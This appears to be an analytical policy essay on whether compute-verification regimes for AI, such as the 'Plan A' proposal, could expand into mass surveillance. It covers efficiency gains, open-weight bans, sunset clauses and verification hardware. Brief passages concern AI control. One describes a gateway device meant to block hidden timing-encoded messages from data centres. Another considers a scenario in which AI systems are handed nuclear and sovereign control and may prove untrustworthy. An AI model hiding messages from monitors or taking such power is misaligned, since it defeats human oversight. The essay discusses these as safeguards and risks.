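An AI Futures Project member replied that surveillance would be worse under nearly all the alternatives the scenario considers, with a full shutdown as the only serious exception. Plan A would at least spread advanced AI among more companies and countries, and would let the public see how developers train and regulate it. The member conceded that the United States and China might adopt Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, but thought they could do the same under any plan. The member added that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models.

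That last concession is important, because if the plan doesn't need such tight caps, its authors could simply loosen them.

Alexander likewise argues that people already live under more surveillance than Plan A would add. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, after about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police and managers decided against it. So OpenAI's staff already read alarming conversations, and doing so didn't prevent these killings. Alexander thinks Plan A's zero data retention for consumers is the only likely way to stop companies from reading users' conversations.

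Another commenter on the review made a similar point. The US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers, so Plan A would mainly remove the option of running a good model at home. Someone replied that the government currently has to demand recorded conversations from a company and give a legal reason. It could lie about the reason, but only to someone who might object, and direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle.

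If officials had access to records of what people ask their AI, some would probably use it. Yank-Jacobs (2026) describes reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. The contract dispute with Anthropic was about data the government could obtain anyway, and a record of what everyone asks their AI would reveal much more.

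Competition might offer some protection. Alexander reports a prediction that, under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. A customer who distrusted one government could then buy from a company in another country. One commenter imagines European governments auditing one another's AI providers because they would need somewhere safe to process state secrets. The reviewer doubts that those governments would extend the same protection to foreigners. The audits might benefit their own citizens, but wouldn't help people in a country that blocks foreign AI.

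The critics can also point to the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, where very fast economic growth in the 2030s creates new dangers, since technology that cures cancer might also help someone make a biological weapon. The governments respond by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all of them monitor heavily. So even in the paper's best case, inspections that began with chips spread to laboratories and factories within a few years. They would still not reach most homes, but would cover much more than the original agreement.

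### When a government wants to leave

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman accepts that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but argues that it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A attracts China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections won't produce an agreement if no division of the benefits satisfies both governments.

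Friedman also rejects the description of the plan as "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He reports that the plan's own estimate is a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6 per cent annually.

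Friedman slightly overstates his point, because monitoring can also reduce the motive to violate an agreement. A government has a reason to comply if it knows its rival would quickly notice a violation and resume the race. But this helps only as long as both governments prefer the agreement to the race, and Friedman expects that they won't.

His argument has two consequences for privacy that he doesn't discuss. A government that is losing confidence in its rival may demand more inspections before it gives up on the agreement, even if the problem is political and no inspection could solve it. If the agreement does collapse, each government would still control data centres full of devices for recording other people's work, and foreign inspectors would no longer be there to see how it used them.

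Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions, and notice periods for withdrawal. These terms would give inspectors less to misuse, but would also do less to restrain a country determined to race to build AI.

### The shrinking threshold

Even if every government acted in good faith, rules based on computing power would cover less each year unless someone tightened them, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of ability, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold.

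Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 operations to train, and the number needed falls by a factor of six each year. After three years, it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does about 1.26 × 10^22 in a year, so the training would fall from about 7,900 H100-years to about 37.

| Years from now | Operations at sixfold gains | H100 chip-years at sixfold gains | H100 chip-years at threefold gains |
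|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 290 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6 | 98 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 33 |

At Alexander's price of $40,000 per H100, enough chips to finish the training in a year would cost about $320 million today and $1.5 million in three years. *Mechanisms to Verify* adds that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year, which would cut the later figure to about $670,000, an amount a rich criminal could afford. By the fourth year, someone with 16 H100s, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could finish in under five months.

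The faster estimate may not hold for long, and some improvements work only on very large systems, so they wouldn't help someone with 37 chips. But even threefold gains would reduce the job to 33 chip-years in five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors who want to detect training to a given level of ability must either monitor more computing power over time or monitor a great deal from the start.

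A fixed legal threshold has the same weakness. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could miss some very capable models as training becomes more efficient. A threshold based on tested ability wouldn't lose coverage this way, but inspectors can test only the models they know about.

Limits on chips would somewhat ease the pressure to widen monitoring, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Toner distinguishes between controlling whoever is at the frontier and keeping a fixed ability out of everyone's hands. The pressure is also weaker if an agreement only has to do the first, because the second requires inspectors to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

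### Six ways to respond, and what each costs

Governments could slow research into better algorithms. Plan A would do this by making companies share their discoveries and by banning methods that regulators consider dangerous. The institute's draft treaty would go further and outlaw some research. Few people do this work, so few would lose any freedom directly, but those few would lose the important freedom to pursue an idea without depending on an official's view of where it might lead.

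Some participants in the online discussion of *AI 2040* would rather restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. One thinks heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips would intrude much less on researchers, but it would leave everyone with less computing power for medicine, science and business. The threshold would also still shrink, though more slowly.

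Restricting publication would be harsher. Another participant wants penalties for sharing new AI methods, and security clearances for anyone who works on them, as governments already require for nuclear weapons. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The argument for these restrictions is that progress depends on sharing. For instance, Google published the transformer, and other companies built their language models on it.

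An AI Futures Project member replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Someone else pointed out that if only the two governments knew about a very efficient method, each could secretly use it without the other finding out. Secrecy would also require monitoring researchers' conversations, since a new algorithm can fit in an email. Of the six responses, this one comes closest to ordinary political surveillance, because officials would have to read what people write to one another to enforce it.

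Limits on consumer hardware would affect far more people, though less deeply. Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many to assemble in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

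This is reassuring about frontier models but much less so about models at a fixed level of ability. Three years of sixfold annual gains would cut the share of devices needed to match today's best models to between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. If there are about 8 billion phones and computers, that is 2 to 4 million devices. Criminals have hijacked networks of that size before. Slow connections between the devices would still make training very difficult, but the plan's mild treatment of consumers depends on its success in slowing research.

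Redesigned chips would probably be the least intrusive solution, since nobody would have to watch the owners. They would still limit what people can do with their own machines, and a government that can require one restriction in every phone may go on to require others.

Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom, but says it has nothing to do with surveillance, since big companies would stop releasing the models and nobody would search people's computers. He also doubts that companies would keep giving away models if each cost $10 billion to train. Governments may object before then. He reports that the United States temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back with extra safeguards. Users of an open-weight model could remove such safeguards.

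The critical reviewer considers this ban central to the surveillance problem because open-weight models let people use AI unobserved. A medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and specialist firms can sell private access to people who lack the equipment. The reviewer compares this to strong encryption. Most people may never use it, but if enough do, using it isn't suspicious, and anyone who comes to need protection can switch to it. The reviewer expects governments to ban open weights anyway but sees no reason to stop opposing the ban.

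In exchange for the ban, Plan A would make companies publish their methods, so that others with enough computing power could build comparable models. Alexander is less hopeful than the authors, since a government could adopt the ban without the openness. His assurance about searches holds only while training is expensive. If university laboratories could train a dangerous model, the ban would have to cover them, and eventually perhaps people's homes.

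The remaining response is to treat the agreement as temporary, as Plan A is meant to be. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that once someone can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few machines. Preventing that altogether might take measures that seem authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. The paper favors finishing the safety research within a decade or two, before the choice becomes urgent.

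This would restrict freedom the least if it worked. But around 2040 in the scenario, once people are very sure that AI systems share human values, they give those systems control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, including nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make everyday policy, and the AI prevents coups and nuclear launches. If the AI is as trustworthy as hoped, mass surveillance might never be necessary. If it isn't, a temporary agreement would have led to a permanent transfer of power. And if the research isn't finished in time, governments will have to choose between letting the controls lapse and making them much more intrusive, probably during a crisis.

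### Limits that could hold the line

The most familiar legal limit is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, but its record is mixed. The law behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to debate the programme and helped to end it. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. That law lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help.

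International inspections have ended on schedule too. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed inspections for 13 years. They stopped in 2001 and never grew into general surveillance of either country. But in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. An expiry date can protect people from continued inspection, but it can also make cheating easier.

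For AI, an expiry date on the law wouldn't be enough, because the monitoring devices would still be on the cables after the law expired. A treaty could require their removal. It could also set a minimum size for the computers that inspectors may examine, which governments could lower only through a new public vote. No AI agreement has tested either rule.

Court rulings on surveillance also show how much depends on who can appear before the court. Starting in 2006, a secret American court that heard only from the government approved the collection of telephone records. An ordinary appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, after Snowden's leak had given opponents proof that they were affected. An independent court therefore enforced the limit, but only after nine years and an illegal leak. In China, the courts answer to the Communist Party. Friedman thinks China is poorly suited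 to independent audits or to believable limits on the Party's discretion, so a safeguard that works in America may not protect anyone there.

Contracts are weaker than either. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) welcomes the conditions in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but argues that more will depend on the safeguards the company builds and its ability to monitor how the model behaves. The essay suggests that companies track mass analysis of people's data as a risk, as they do cyberattacks and biological weapons.

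The technical approach is to build devices that can't reveal much, whoever controls them. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that current technology forces a choice between oversight and privacy, and that better hardware could let people prove they haven't misused AI without revealing anything else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design much like the one in the previous section, in which inspectors hold only hashes and receive only an agreed verdict from a secure room.

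*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway device for the cables of a data centre. The device would block hidden messages, including any encoded in the exact timing of the data, and wouldn't need a processor that both sides have to trust. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team, but nobody has built one yet.

A device like this would make it much harder for inspectors to read everyone's conversations, but governments could still agree to have it check for more things. Cankaya describes the network-tap system as a "versatile platform" that could distinguish training from ordinary use, but could also, with the same hardware, check that people use only approved models and not for forbidden purposes. A secure room that reports whether a conversation involves a biological weapon could, with different software, report whether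 it involves a strike or a banned religion.

The software in the secure room therefore needs as much protection as the data. If any change to it required the consent of both countries, neither could widen the search alone, but two governments that both wanted to find dissidents could still agree to do so. In countries where citizens and courts can challenge the government, publishing the list of permitted questions would let them object.

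Some of this would be fairly cheap to test. The American think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification. Independent teams could then try to extract private conversations from the data centre, both by attacking the devices and by posing as officials who want to add one more question.
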